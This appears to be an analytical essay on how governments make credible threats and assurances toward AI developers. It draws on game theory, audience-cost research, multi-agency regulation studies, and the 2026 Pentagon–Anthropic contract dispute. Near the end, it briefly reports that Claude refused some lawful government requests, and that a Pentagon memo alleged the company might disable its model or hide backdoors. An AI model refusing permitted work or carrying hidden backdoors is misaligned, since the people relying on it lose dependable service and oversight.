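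Schelling's game shows how a public commitment differs from spending in advance. If the developer carries on, the government's payoff is 2 for leaving it alone and 1 for punishing it. Suppose the president has publicly set a date, and the government would lose 2 points of political standing by backing down. Leaving the developer alone is now worth 0, so the government prefers to punish it. If the government had instead spent 2 points on inspectors beforehand, both payoffs would fall by 2 and it would still prefer to leave the developer alone. The spending works only by persuading the developer that it had misjudged how much the government cares.

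Real measures often both cost money and make a threat more attractive to carry out. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops is expensive but also improves the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive later. Once a formal model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Hiring compute auditors similarly costs a government money and makes it easier to catch a company that cheats.

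Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added instalment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which the sender can partly recover by following through. In experiments, all four mechanisms could improve credibility when costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when costs were low. An agency incurs a reducible cost if it buys a substitute for a developer's model before threatening to drop the model, because it can recoup the price only by switching.

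### Do leaders pay for backing down?

The best-known way for a leader to tie hands is through *audience costs*, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate, and audience costs grow as the public confrontation continues. A leader who keeps escalating reveals a willingness to fight. Escalation can also commit a leader to fighting who was unwilling at the start.

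Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested for audience costs with experiments inside opinion surveys. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but 49% disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, compared with 33% for the one who stayed out. This 16-point difference is the audience cost, and it grew with the level of escalation.

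This shows that many people dislike empty threats when asked about one in a survey, but not that their dislike makes a threat credible. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) objected that Tomz had not compared the political support a president loses by backing down with the support lost by going to war. A president who would lose 16 points by retreating and 25 by fighting still has reason to retreat.

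Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, went to the history of crises since 1945, among them Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any sign of audience costs at work. They gave four reasons:

- Leaders avoid threats that leave no way out. They prefer to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", and can later argue that the warning covered something else.
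- Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier statement. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.
- Voters care about national honour whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat.
- Authoritarian governments on the receiving end do not see democratic politics in the way the theory requires.

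The experiments and the histories can both be right, because Tomz measured what happens to leaders caught in a plain bluff, and the histories suggest that leaders try to avoid being caught in one. Vagueness helps them avoid it, but also leaves the target unsure what to do.

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, report a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, who have to interpret such signals. Tying hands and sinking costs both affected the members' judgements of resolve, and the public responded to both as well.

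In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) applied statistical learning to more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, and compared Soviet actions and statements with the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve. Material actions influenced those assessments most, and private statements influenced them more than public ones did. The second finding counts against the idea that a threat is more credible when it is made in front of an audience. Their explanation is that policymakers have too much information to process, and a private message is more precise than a speech made to several audiences at once.

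The Berlin result comes from one long crisis between two nuclear powers, so it is weak evidence about letters to software companies. But it fits the practical point about precision. A private letter that names the training run, the date and the office in charge may be more credible than an angry public post.

Audience costs are probably small in disputes with AI developers, because few voters would know whether Commerce had followed through on a letter about training compute. Officials can also commit themselves in another way. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling described handing the threat to an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying it out. For a regulator, the equivalent is a statute that requires a fine for each day of violation. Such a law raises p_r, because officials cannot easily let a violator off. If it also forbids penalties where no violation has occurred, it lowers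 p_c.

Schelling observed that seeming perfectly rational and in control does not always help someone making a threat. A developer may well believe that an impulsive official will punish defiance, but it has less reason to believe that the same official will leave it alone if it obeys.

### Why punishment can follow compliance

Threats fail more often than they succeed, even when the state making them is strong. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, cites three counts of American threats against other countries, with success rates of 18%, 29% and 31%. "Stronger" states in general got what they demanded 36% of the time. These figures leave out cases where the target gave in before anyone made a threat, so they probably understate the value of power. They still suggest that a threat's success depends mostly on something other than power.

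Pauly explains this with the *assurance dilemma*, in which steps that make a government's threat more believable tend to make its promise of restraint less believable. In the formula, this problem arises when p_r and p_c rise together. American governments seem to give assurance little thought. Pauly counted threats and coercive assurances in US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 and found thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

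Targets have three main reasons to fear punishment after they comply. They often face several demands at once, so yielding on one leaves the others unmet. They may face several coercers, each of whom can punish them separately. And a concession can reveal something that invites new threats.

Pauly offers a remedy for each of these fears. A coercer can attach a separate penalty to each demand, so that a target that complies with only some demands avoids some of the penalties. For example, an office that wanted both a pause and a compute disclosure might say which penalty it would lift for each. A coercer can also show that it controls anyone else who might punish the target, which is much harder when several offices can impose their own penalties.

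The last remedy is to show the target what the coercer already knows, so that a confession reveals nothing new. This suits compute disclosure well. If Commerce tells a developer that it already has the delivery records for 50,000 chips and an estimate of their electricity use, the developer risks less by confirming the number. Officials may hesitate to share this evidence because it could also help the company work out what they don't know.

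Pauly studies attempts to stop the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, drawing on government archives, interviews and, for Iraq, recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. Pauly argues that what works when the stakes are this high should also work when they are lower. The basic logic plausibly carries over, but the size of the problem may differ a lot because a company, unlike Saddam Hussein, can go to court if a US agency punishes it even though it obeyed.

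### From states to companies

Regulators deal with the same companies for years, and other companies watch. Schelling noted that someone who would gain nothing from carrying out a particular threat may do so anyway to make future threats believable. Studies of regulation give some idea of how much a reputation for following through is worth.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two thirds the following year, and other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the mill that was fined. Managers at the other mills had apparently learned about their regulator from the fine and revised p_r upwards. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

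Frontier developers are few and watch each other closely, so a penalty against one should quickly influence the others. OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-5.6 soon after the June directive against Anthropic is consistent with this, though one case cannot show much. A mill's permit limits what it may discharge, so when a neighbour was fined, the manager could see what to avoid. The June directive, by contrast, was unpublished. It showed other developers that the government was willing to act, but not how to avoid a penalty. An unexplained penalty can therefore raise p_c as well as p_r.

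Companies often comply without any explicit threat. Parrillo (2019), in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, interviewed 135 people in agencies, industry and advocacy groups about guidance, the documents in which an agency sets out how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion. Guidance does not legally bind companies, but many follow it as if it did. A company that needs an agency's approval for its products has a strong reason to do as the agency suggests. A company that the agency inspects continually wants to stay on good terms with it. Compliance staff may favour caution, and a company may fear enforcement proceedings even if it expects to win, because the accusation alone would hurt it.

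Approval matters less for frontier models, which need no federal licence, but the other pressures apply to some degree. A developer that sends unreleased models to CAISI will soon deal with the same government again, so a refusal today can cause many small problems later. In the formula, these belong in F, although no official ever names them. Parrillo's interviews explain why people in regulated companies feel bound, but they do not measure how often companies comply.

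### The case for agency threats

Some scholars think regulators should use threats deliberately. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defended warning letters, speeches and private meetings as ways to regulate industries that are changing quickly. An agency that makes a binding rule too early may write a bad guess into law, but the technology may change before it can finish a careful one. A threat is quick to make and easy to revise. Wu thought the case for threats was much weaker in mature industries, where the agency knows enough to write a proper rule.

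Brito (2014) objected in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* that such threats let agencies avoid public comment and court review. A company that gives in quietly leaves nothing for a judge to examine, so nobody finds out whether the agency had the power it implied. The Constitution also limits some kinds of informal pressure.

Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, made the more practical criticism that agencies that begin with informal measures may never adopt firmer ones. The Food and Drug Administration issued a draft policy on medical software in the late 1980s and was still relying on it long after the technology had outgrown it. Cortez suggested that a regulator worried about acting too early should write a binding rule with an expiry date.

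Frontier AI fits Wu's conditions about as well as any industry could, and an informal threat may be the only tool quick enough to hold back one release for a few weeks. For a pause of several months, however, the developer needs to know what will end the pause and whether the next official will honour the terms, and an official can't settle either question with a phone call. Cortez's temporary rule would take longer to prepare, but it would put the assurance in writing and state an end date, which the company would otherwise have to take on trust.

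### When the government needs the company

A government that punishes an AI developer may also hurt itself, because it may be using the developer's models and may need the developer's engineers to explain what those models can do. A state that threatens a rival rarely depends on that rival for its own daily work.

Dependence on a developer weakens the government's threat to punish it. Schelling required a punishment that the threatener can tolerate for as long as it takes, and an agency that has built its work around one model may not tolerate losing it for long. Dependence also strengthens the government's promise not to punish a developer that complies. Suppose that in Schelling's game, lost services reduce the government's payoff from punishing the developer by 4 points. If the developer pauses, the government gets 4 by leaving it alone and only 1 by punishing it, so the developer no longer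 needs a formal promise. If the developer carries on, the government gets 2 by leaving it alone and −3 by punishing it. The government would then prefer to punish only if backing down reduced its payoff by more than 5 points, compared with more than 1 before.

A government that uses a developer's models can make its threat more believable by having a second supplier ready before it makes the demand. It can also choose a punishment that does not cut off its own supply, such as a fine instead of a ban on buying the developer's models.

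## What changes when several offices speak at once?

The compliance formula treats the government as one actor with one intention. A US developer might receive demands from the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the NSA in the same month, and each can harm it in a different way. The formula still works if p_r means the chance that at least one office punishes a developer that refuses, and p_c the chance that at least one office punishes a developer that has complied. Both numbers then depend on whether an office can punish on its own and whether an office that makes a deal can hold the others to it.

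### Three offices and one penalty

Suppose three offices each make a demand of the same developer. If the developer ignores a demand, the office that made it is willing to punish with probability 0.5, independently of the other two. The penalty, such as losing the right to sell its best model, costs the developer F = 100 and can happen only once. Meeting one office's demand costs the developer C = 30, and that office then leaves it alone.

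If all three offices must agree before anyone punishes, p_r is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. A company that satisfies one office is safe, since that office will no longer agree to a punishment, so p_c is 0. But complying costs the company 30 and saves it an expected penalty of only 12.5, so the threat is too weak and the company refuses.

If any one office can punish alone, a company that refuses escapes punishment only when all three are unwilling to punish, so p_r is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. The threat is now very strong. But a company that satisfies one office still faces the other two, and the chance that at least one of them punishes it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. As before, complying reduces the risk by only 0.125, so the company refuses, this time because the assurance is too weak.

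If any office may still punish alone but a settlement with one binds all three, the threat stays at 0.875 and p_c falls to 0, so complying saves the company 87.5.

| Who can punish, and who can settle | p_r | p_c | (p_r − p_c) × F | C | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three must agree to punish | 0.125 | 0 | 12.5 | 30 | Refuses |
| Any one may punish; each settles for itself | 0.875 | 0.75 | 12.5 | 30 | Refuses |
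| Any one may punish; one settlement binds all | 0.875 | 0 | 87.5 | 30 | Complies |

A single office with the same willingness would have secured compliance, since 0.5 × 100 = 50 exceeds 30. With a second office, the developer would no longer comply, because the gap between p_r and p_c falls to 0.25 and 0.25 × 100 = 25 is less than 30. The gap is the same whether both offices must agree or either may act.

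In general, if n offices are each willing to punish with probability p, the gap is pⁿ when all must agree, and p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ when any one may punish and each settles only for itself. Suppose officials react to a refusal by raising p from 0.5 to 0.8. If all three offices must agree, the saving from compliance rises to 51.2, and the developer gives in. If any one may punish, the saving drops to 3.2, because at least one of the two offices the developer has not satisfied is now almost certain to act. Officials therefore need to know which arrangement they have before they decide to sound more determined.

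The example's most important assumption is probably that the company can suffer the penalty only once. If each office could impose its own fine of 100, satisfying an office would always remove an expected loss of 50, so the company would satisfy all three. The problem is therefore worst for drastic measures, such as taking a model off the market, and less severe for fines that add up.

The result also depends on whether the offices decide independently. If all three follow the president's mood, they are either all willing to punish or all unwilling. If they must agree before punishing, p_r rises to 0.5 and the threat works. If each can punish alone, satisfying one office achieves nothing, because the other two are just as likely to punish as before.

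The company could also try to satisfy all three offices. If their demands are separate, doing so costs 90 and saves 87.5, so the company refuses by a small margin. If all three want the same thing, one payment of 30 satisfies them all. If their demands contradict each other, the company cannot protect itself from all three, however much it spends.

*The More the Merrier* (Biber, 2012) draws a similar distinction between arrangements in which one agency can veto another's actions and those in which each agency can act alone. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, for example, effectively holds a veto over federal projects that threaten endangered species. A developer lobbying to prevent a punishment has to win over only one office if all must agree, but every office if each can act alone.

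The United States mostly resembles the case in which any one office may punish a developer. Commerce's export controls and the Pentagon's power to exclude suppliers rest on different laws, and neither department needs the other's consent to act. CAISI could tell a developer that its model had passed every test, but could not stop either department from acting.

### How a developer reads mixed signals

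A company has to interpret what officials tell it before it can estimate any of these chances. Mixed signals are messages from different offices that imply different demands, penalties or degrees of resolve. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how mixed signals change the company's estimates.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the government is serious about a pause, and hears from two offices that are each right 80% of the time. An office will signal that the government is serious with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.2 if it isn't, so one such message moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8. A second, independent message to the same effect moves them to 16:1, or 0.94. But if the second office signals that the government is *not* serious, the odds return to 1:1, and the developer is as uncertain as it was before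 either office spoke.

That change can decide whether the developer complies. Suppose a serious government punishes refusal with probability 0.6, an unserious one never does, and p_c is 0.1 either way. With F = 100 and C = 30 as before, if the offices agree, p_r is about 0.56. Complying then lowers the expected penalty by about 46, which is more than C, so the developer complies. If the offices disagree, p_r is 0.3 and complying lowers the expected penalty by only 20, so the developer refuses.

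Agreement between two offices is weaker evidence if one repeats the other. Suppose the second office copies the first half the time and otherwise judges for itself. If the government is serious, the chance that both report it is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72. If it isn't, the chance that both wrongly report that it is serious is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12. After hearing both, the developer's belief that the government is serious is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.12), or about 0.86, compared with 0.94 if the offices judged independently. If the second office always copies, the belief stays at 0.8, and the same letter from ten departments wouldn't raise it.

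Disagreement still counts in full, though, because an office that contradicts the first one clearly hasn't copied it, so the developer still returns to 0.5. A government whose offices usually repeat each other therefore gains little when they agree, but when one disagrees it loses as much as it would if they were independent.

Real offices also differ in how much they know. If a source that is right 90% of the time reports that the government is serious, and one that is right 60% of the time reports the opposite, the developer ends up about 86% confident that the government is serious. A developer would reasonably trust the office that controls the penalty more than one that has only heard about it. In 2026, however, developers have few past cases from which to learn which office to believe.

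Central banks offer some evidence on what happens when officials speak separately, because financial markets react to how people interpret their statements. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, warned in *The Quiet Revolution* (2004) that a central bank speaking with too many voices may have no voice at all. Ehrmann and Fratzscher compared the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank in *Communication by Central Bank Committee Members* (2007). Members of the Federal Reserve's committee spoke much more individually than their European counterparts, but markets predicted the decisions of the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank about equally well. In later work on the Federal Reserve, Ehrmann and Fratzscher found that markets predicted decisions less well when members' statements about policy diverged more.

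These findings are consistent if officials speaking separately does some harm, but the harm is tolerable when people know who will decide and when. The Federal Reserve's committee votes on a published date and announces one interest rate, which supersedes whatever its members said beforehand. A developer with conflicting letters from Commerce and the NSA has no such date. Traders can also revise a forecast easily, while a company that stops a training run because it misread an official can't recover the lost time.

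### Why a rival's support counts for more

*Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (Schultz, 1998) models a case in which the second speaker has its own reasons to disagree. A government threatens a foreign state, and the opposition party at home publicly supports or opposes the threat. The opposition knows roughly as much as the government about whether the country is ready to fight, and it wants to win the next election.

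If the threat is genuine and likely to succeed, an opposition that resists it risks having opposed a popular victory. If the government is bluffing, the opposition gains by resisting, because it can take credit when the government backs down. The foreign state can therefore learn from the opposition's choice. Support strengthens the threat because the opposition would have liked to withhold it, and dissent weakens the threat. A government that expects to be exposed also bluffs less often, so in Schultz's model open political competition can make war less likely. Schultz later used the example of the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain's Liberal opposition backed the government's firm line against France and the French withdrew from the disputed fort on the Nile.

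Bayes's rule shows why the rival's support is such strong evidence that a demand is serious. In this example, a developer again starts with a 0.5 probability that the demand is serious, and a second office then endorses it or dissents. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Second office | Endorses a serious demand | Endorses a bluff | Belief after endorsement | Belief after dissent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
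| Nearly always loyal | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Has reasons to object | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

An endorsement from an office loyal to the requesting agency is almost worthless, because the developer would have heard it whether or not the request had merit. If the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, endorsed an NSA request for a pause, developers would have good reason to take the request more seriously. An endorsement from another intelligence agency would probably add less.

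Agreement among offices is informative to a developer only if the developer believes that the offices were free to disagree. A White House that wants its offices to agree in public could forbid dissent, but then every office would endorse every demand, and the developer would learn nothing from the endorsements.

Schultz's reasoning applies only partly to agencies. An opposition party wants votes and gains from exposing a bluff, but an agency might object because it wants a bigger budget or resents another agency's intrusion. If it would object as often to a serious demand as to a bluff, its objection should not change the developer's belief about whether the demand is serious. The developer may not be able to tell why an agency is objecting. Dissent can also change the outcome directly if the dissenting office controls a step required for the punishment.

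### Several principals and one agent

Offices can also get in each other's way when all of them are sincere and want roughly the same thing. Economists study this problem as *common agency*. An agent's actions affect other people, the principals, who try to influence the agent with rewards and penalties. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyses what happens when several principals set these separately. One of its examples is a firm that answers to several levels of government, or to separate agencies at the same level.

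In the model, each principal announces a scheme that ties payments to results. The agent adds up all the schemes and chooses what to do. The principals see the result but not the agent's effort, so they may reward or punish the agent for luck.

The combined scheme achieves whatever the agent ends up doing at the lowest possible cost, but the agent usually does the wrong amount. Bernheim and Whinston showed that, under some technical conditions, the agent makes too little effort when the desired result requires it. Each of the J principals weighs only 1/J of the gain from extra effort against the full extra cost of encouraging it, so each relies on the others.

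Avinash Dixit worked out a simple version in *The Making of Economic Policy* (1996). Let the strength of incentives be the share of the full value of extra effort that the agent receives. A strength of 1 means that the agent benefits from its effort exactly as much as the principals do together. With n principals who do not coordinate, the strength is

1 ÷ (1 + n × k)

where k combines the agent's dislike of risk, how quickly the cost of effort rises, and how much luck affects the result. When nothing but effort affects the result, k is 0.

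| k | One office | Three uncoordinated offices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Three offices don't weaken incentives when k is 0, but halve their strength when k is 1. This suggests that uncoordinated offices should have less trouble with a demand they can verify than with a vague one. Luck hardly matters when auditors can see from a developer's logs that pretraining has stopped, but it matters a great deal when officials want the company to "take more care" and judge it by whether accidents happen.

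In Dixit's fuller model, the outcome is worse because the principals want different things from the same agent, which gives each a reason to discourage work for the others. For example, one office might want a developer's best engineers to fix the company's security while another wants them to prepare a model for military use. Whatever one office does to attract the engineers makes them less available to the other, so much of the two offices' influence may cancel out.

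These models assume that principals can adjust rewards and penalties freely and that everyone understands the combined scheme. US agencies can use only the penalties Congress gave them, so Dixit's formula is a poor guide to the size of the effect in any real dispute. The tendency of each office to underinvest seems more robust.

Bernheim and Whinston found two remedies besides direct cooperation. The principals can deal with the agent only through an intermediary, or someone who does not deal with the agent directly can pay the principals in a way that aligns their interests. Payments among principals who can all still deal with the agent directly do not change what the agent does. For a government, this implies that appointing one office to negotiate with a developer achieves little if the others keep contacting the company directly.

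Inspection has a similar problem. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) models several legislative overseers who can each pay to investigate an agency. The others also learn whatever one of them finds, so each would prefer that someone else pay. Suppose an audit of a developer's compute costs 10 and is worth 6 to each of three offices. It is worth 18 to the government as a whole, but no office would pay for it alone. All three offices might therefore demand an audit without any of them sending an auditor.

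The office making a demand may answer to several others. Whitford (2005), in *The Pursuit of Political Control by Multiple Principals*, studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency enforced hazardous-waste policy while presidents and Congress competed to control it. Their successive interventions shifted the agency's enforcement back and forth. A developer's correct estimate of an agency's resolve may therefore be out of date after the next hearing or change of leadership. The study doesn't show how the regulated companies responded.

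### Banks with alternating examiners

The best-measured evidence of inconsistent regulators comes from American banking. A state-chartered bank answers to both a state regulator and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Regulators are usually hard to compare because companies choose the one they expect to suit them. The mortgage lender Countrywide, for instance, switched federal regulators in 2007 after its old ones began to look more critically at its business.

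Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by using a rule that removed the choice of examiner. After a 1994 law, federal and state examiners took turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Whether a bank got a tough or a gentle examiner therefore depended on the calendar, not on its condition. The study compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010. Both used the CAMELS scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 and covers areas such as capital, management and earnings.

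Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners, making 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened after a federal visit and improved slightly after the next state visit. The two disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion.

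While a federal examiner was in charge, the banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiner arrived, which suggests that banks cleaned up their accounts in preparation for the stricter examiner. Each extra quarter of federal oversight had a modest effect, equal to 3% to 5% of the normal variation within a bank, and lending did not slow.

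Agarwal and colleagues thought it unlikely that two alternating regulators complement each other, with a quick check one year and a thorough one the next, because a less thorough examiner would then have no reason to reverse the thorough one's decisions. They also studied what happened when the alternation replaced yearly oversight by both regulators. The banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks outside the scheme, and the banks reported fewer bad loans, probably because the stricter regulator lost some of its influence once it came only every other time.

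Banks were more likely to get into serious trouble later if their examiners had disagreed and the federal one had been harsher. A one-standard-deviation increase in that disagreement was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of such trouble. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of ratings, because the calendar determined who examined a bank but not how much the examiners disagreed. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that a causal reading would need further assumptions. Their 2013 abstract said that inconsistency adversely affects regulation, but the abstract of the article published in 2014 said only that it "may adversely impact" regulation.

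State regulators had reasons to be sceptical, and the association of state bank supervisors sent the four economists formal comments (CSBS 2012). Two of the economists worked at Federal Reserve Banks when they circulated an earlier version of the paper, and the Federal Reserve was one of the regulators they were comparing. Their employment doesn't explain the pattern in the ratings, but it is a reason to take some care before concluding that the states were too soft rather than that the federal examiners were too strict.

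The reasons for the difference are relevant to AI. State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, presumably because closing or restraining a bank would put local people out of work. They were also more lenient in states that spent less on training them. The study found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of being hired by them. Two honest offices can therefore apply the same rule differently because they care about different things or have different staff. An office responsible for American competitiveness may read the same pause order more leniently than one responsible for keeping secrets.

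However, the banks in the study were quite unlike frontier developers. Most were small, and the scheme covered only those that already had one of the two best ratings. Their regulators shared a rating scale, had decades of practice, and took turns examining them, so a bank did not normally get a strict order from one examiner and a lenient one from the other on the same day. The study is good evidence that shared rules do not guarantee consistent enforcement, but it cannot show how a developer would respond to two conflicting demands.

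The 2008 collapse of Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in US history, is closer to that situation because two federal bodies oversaw the bank at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that blamed the collapse largely on delayed action caused by inconsistent oversight by the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC. The financial crisis was severe enough that the bank might have failed under a single regulator too.

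### What overlapping agencies cost companies

Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, tried to measure the effect of divided regulation across the whole US economy. They collected the rules, proposed rules and notices that federal agencies had published since 1994 in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal. A computer program sorted the text into 100 topics. For each topic they worked out every agency's share of the words and calculated

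fragmentation = 1 − (the sum of the squared shares)

If one agency writes everything on a topic, the score is 0. If one writes 75% and another 25%, it is 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.375. Nuclear materials scored about that, while freedom of information, which concerns nearly every agency, scored about 0.95. The economists then estimated from the text of each company's annual reports how much each topic mattered to it, and so how fragmented its regulation was.

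Companies did worse in the year after their regulation became more fragmented. A rise of one standard deviation in fragmentation was associated with an increase in overhead costs, relative to the company's assets, of 3.8% of a standard deviation. Productivity fell by 3.2% of a standard deviation and return on assets by about 5%. Fewer competitors entered the industry, and more left. These effects are small for any one company, but they appeared across many measures and persisted after controlling for the amount of regulation. The final version of the study, published in *The Journal of Finance* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025), reached the same conclusions. It used 60,573 company-years of data, according to a summary by Kalmenovitz and colleagues (2026).

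Companies might suffer because agencies ask for the same thing twice or because they ask for inconsistent things. To separate the two, Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at topics where agencies wrote most of their documents jointly, since agencies writing together are unlikely to contradict each other. For companies that dealt mainly with these topics, the estimated effect on overhead costs was 0.432, compared with 0.545 on average. They concluded that inconsistency does more damage than duplication.

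That conclusion is plausible, but these two numbers don't fully support it. The effect was only about a fifth smaller when agencies wrote documents jointly. Some of the remaining effect could still come from contradictions, because agencies also write separate documents on topics they mostly handle together, so the comparison doesn't establish how much of the total is due to contradictions.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* also reports that the structure of regulation matters more than its volume, and that overlapping, often uncoordinated agencies deter marginal deals. Similarly, the company in the three-office example can meet three identical demands much more easily than three different ones.

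Kalmenovitz and colleagues found little sign that fragmentation helps companies by letting them play agencies off against each other. Companies with more fragmented regulation spent less on lobbying, perhaps because they did not know where to direct the money. Other research suggests that one agency's attention can make another's work easier. *Spillovers from Regulatory Fragmentation* (2024) found that US companies with more fragmented regulation paid higher effective tax rates. If that is because scrutiny from other agencies makes aggressive tax planning harder to get away with, divided oversight may improve compliance in one area while raising costs in others. A developer that had to keep accurate compute logs for one office would likewise find it harder to mislead another.

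This research measures costs, growth and taxes over many years, mostly for companies under settled rules. It does not measure whether companies obeyed a particular order, and a profitable developer could easily absorb higher overheads. The method would also miss much of what happened to AI developers in 2026. Kalmenovitz and colleagues left out presidential documents, so their method would not have counted the executive order on model testing. The unpublished June directive to Anthropic and the NSA's private request would not have appeared in the Federal Register.

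## What happened when the Pentagon made demands of Anthropic in 2026?

The lawsuits that followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic put emails, memos and accounts of private meetings into the public record. These records help show how one developer weighed one demand, which studies of thousands of companies cannot do.

### The contract and the two exceptions

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies, as the Congressional Research Service reports.

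Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon accepted both limits at first, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

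In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new use of Claude, on the department's GenAI.mil platform. Officials now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which left Michael little room to grant exceptions.

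Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not adequately protect Americans. Amodei told Michael that these were judgments about how the models behave, not about how the military should run its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

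According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Officials objected to a supplier having a veto. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) adds that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, so commanders could not be certain it would perform a lawful task when they needed it.

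If both sides meant what they said, the two exceptions would have blocked very little that the department planned to do. The disagreement was mostly about who would decide what was allowed if those plans changed.

### The February deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it did not, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or the department might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

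This demand was much clearer than "pause training". The Pentagon specified the clause, the hour of the deadline and the possible penalties, and Anthropic could comply by signing a contract.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense, and called the decision final.

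Hegseth signed the designations afterwards, on March 3, under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains and defines risk more broadly.

### Could both threats be true?

Hegseth had threatened both to force Anthropic to supply the Pentagon and to ban it from doing so. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California lawsuit, found these threats hard to reconcile, because using the Defense Production Act to compel supply would have meant that the company was essential to national security, not a threat to it.

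Whether the threats conflict depends on what the risk was supposed to be. If the restrictions were the risk, the threats are reasonably consistent. An unrestricted Claude would be valuable and a restricted one might fail in the middle of an operation, so the department could either force the removal of the restrictions or stop using the product. But Michael's memo justifying the designation described a "hostile" company that might disable its model or hide backdoors in it, and nobody who believed that would want to compel the same company to supply the next version.

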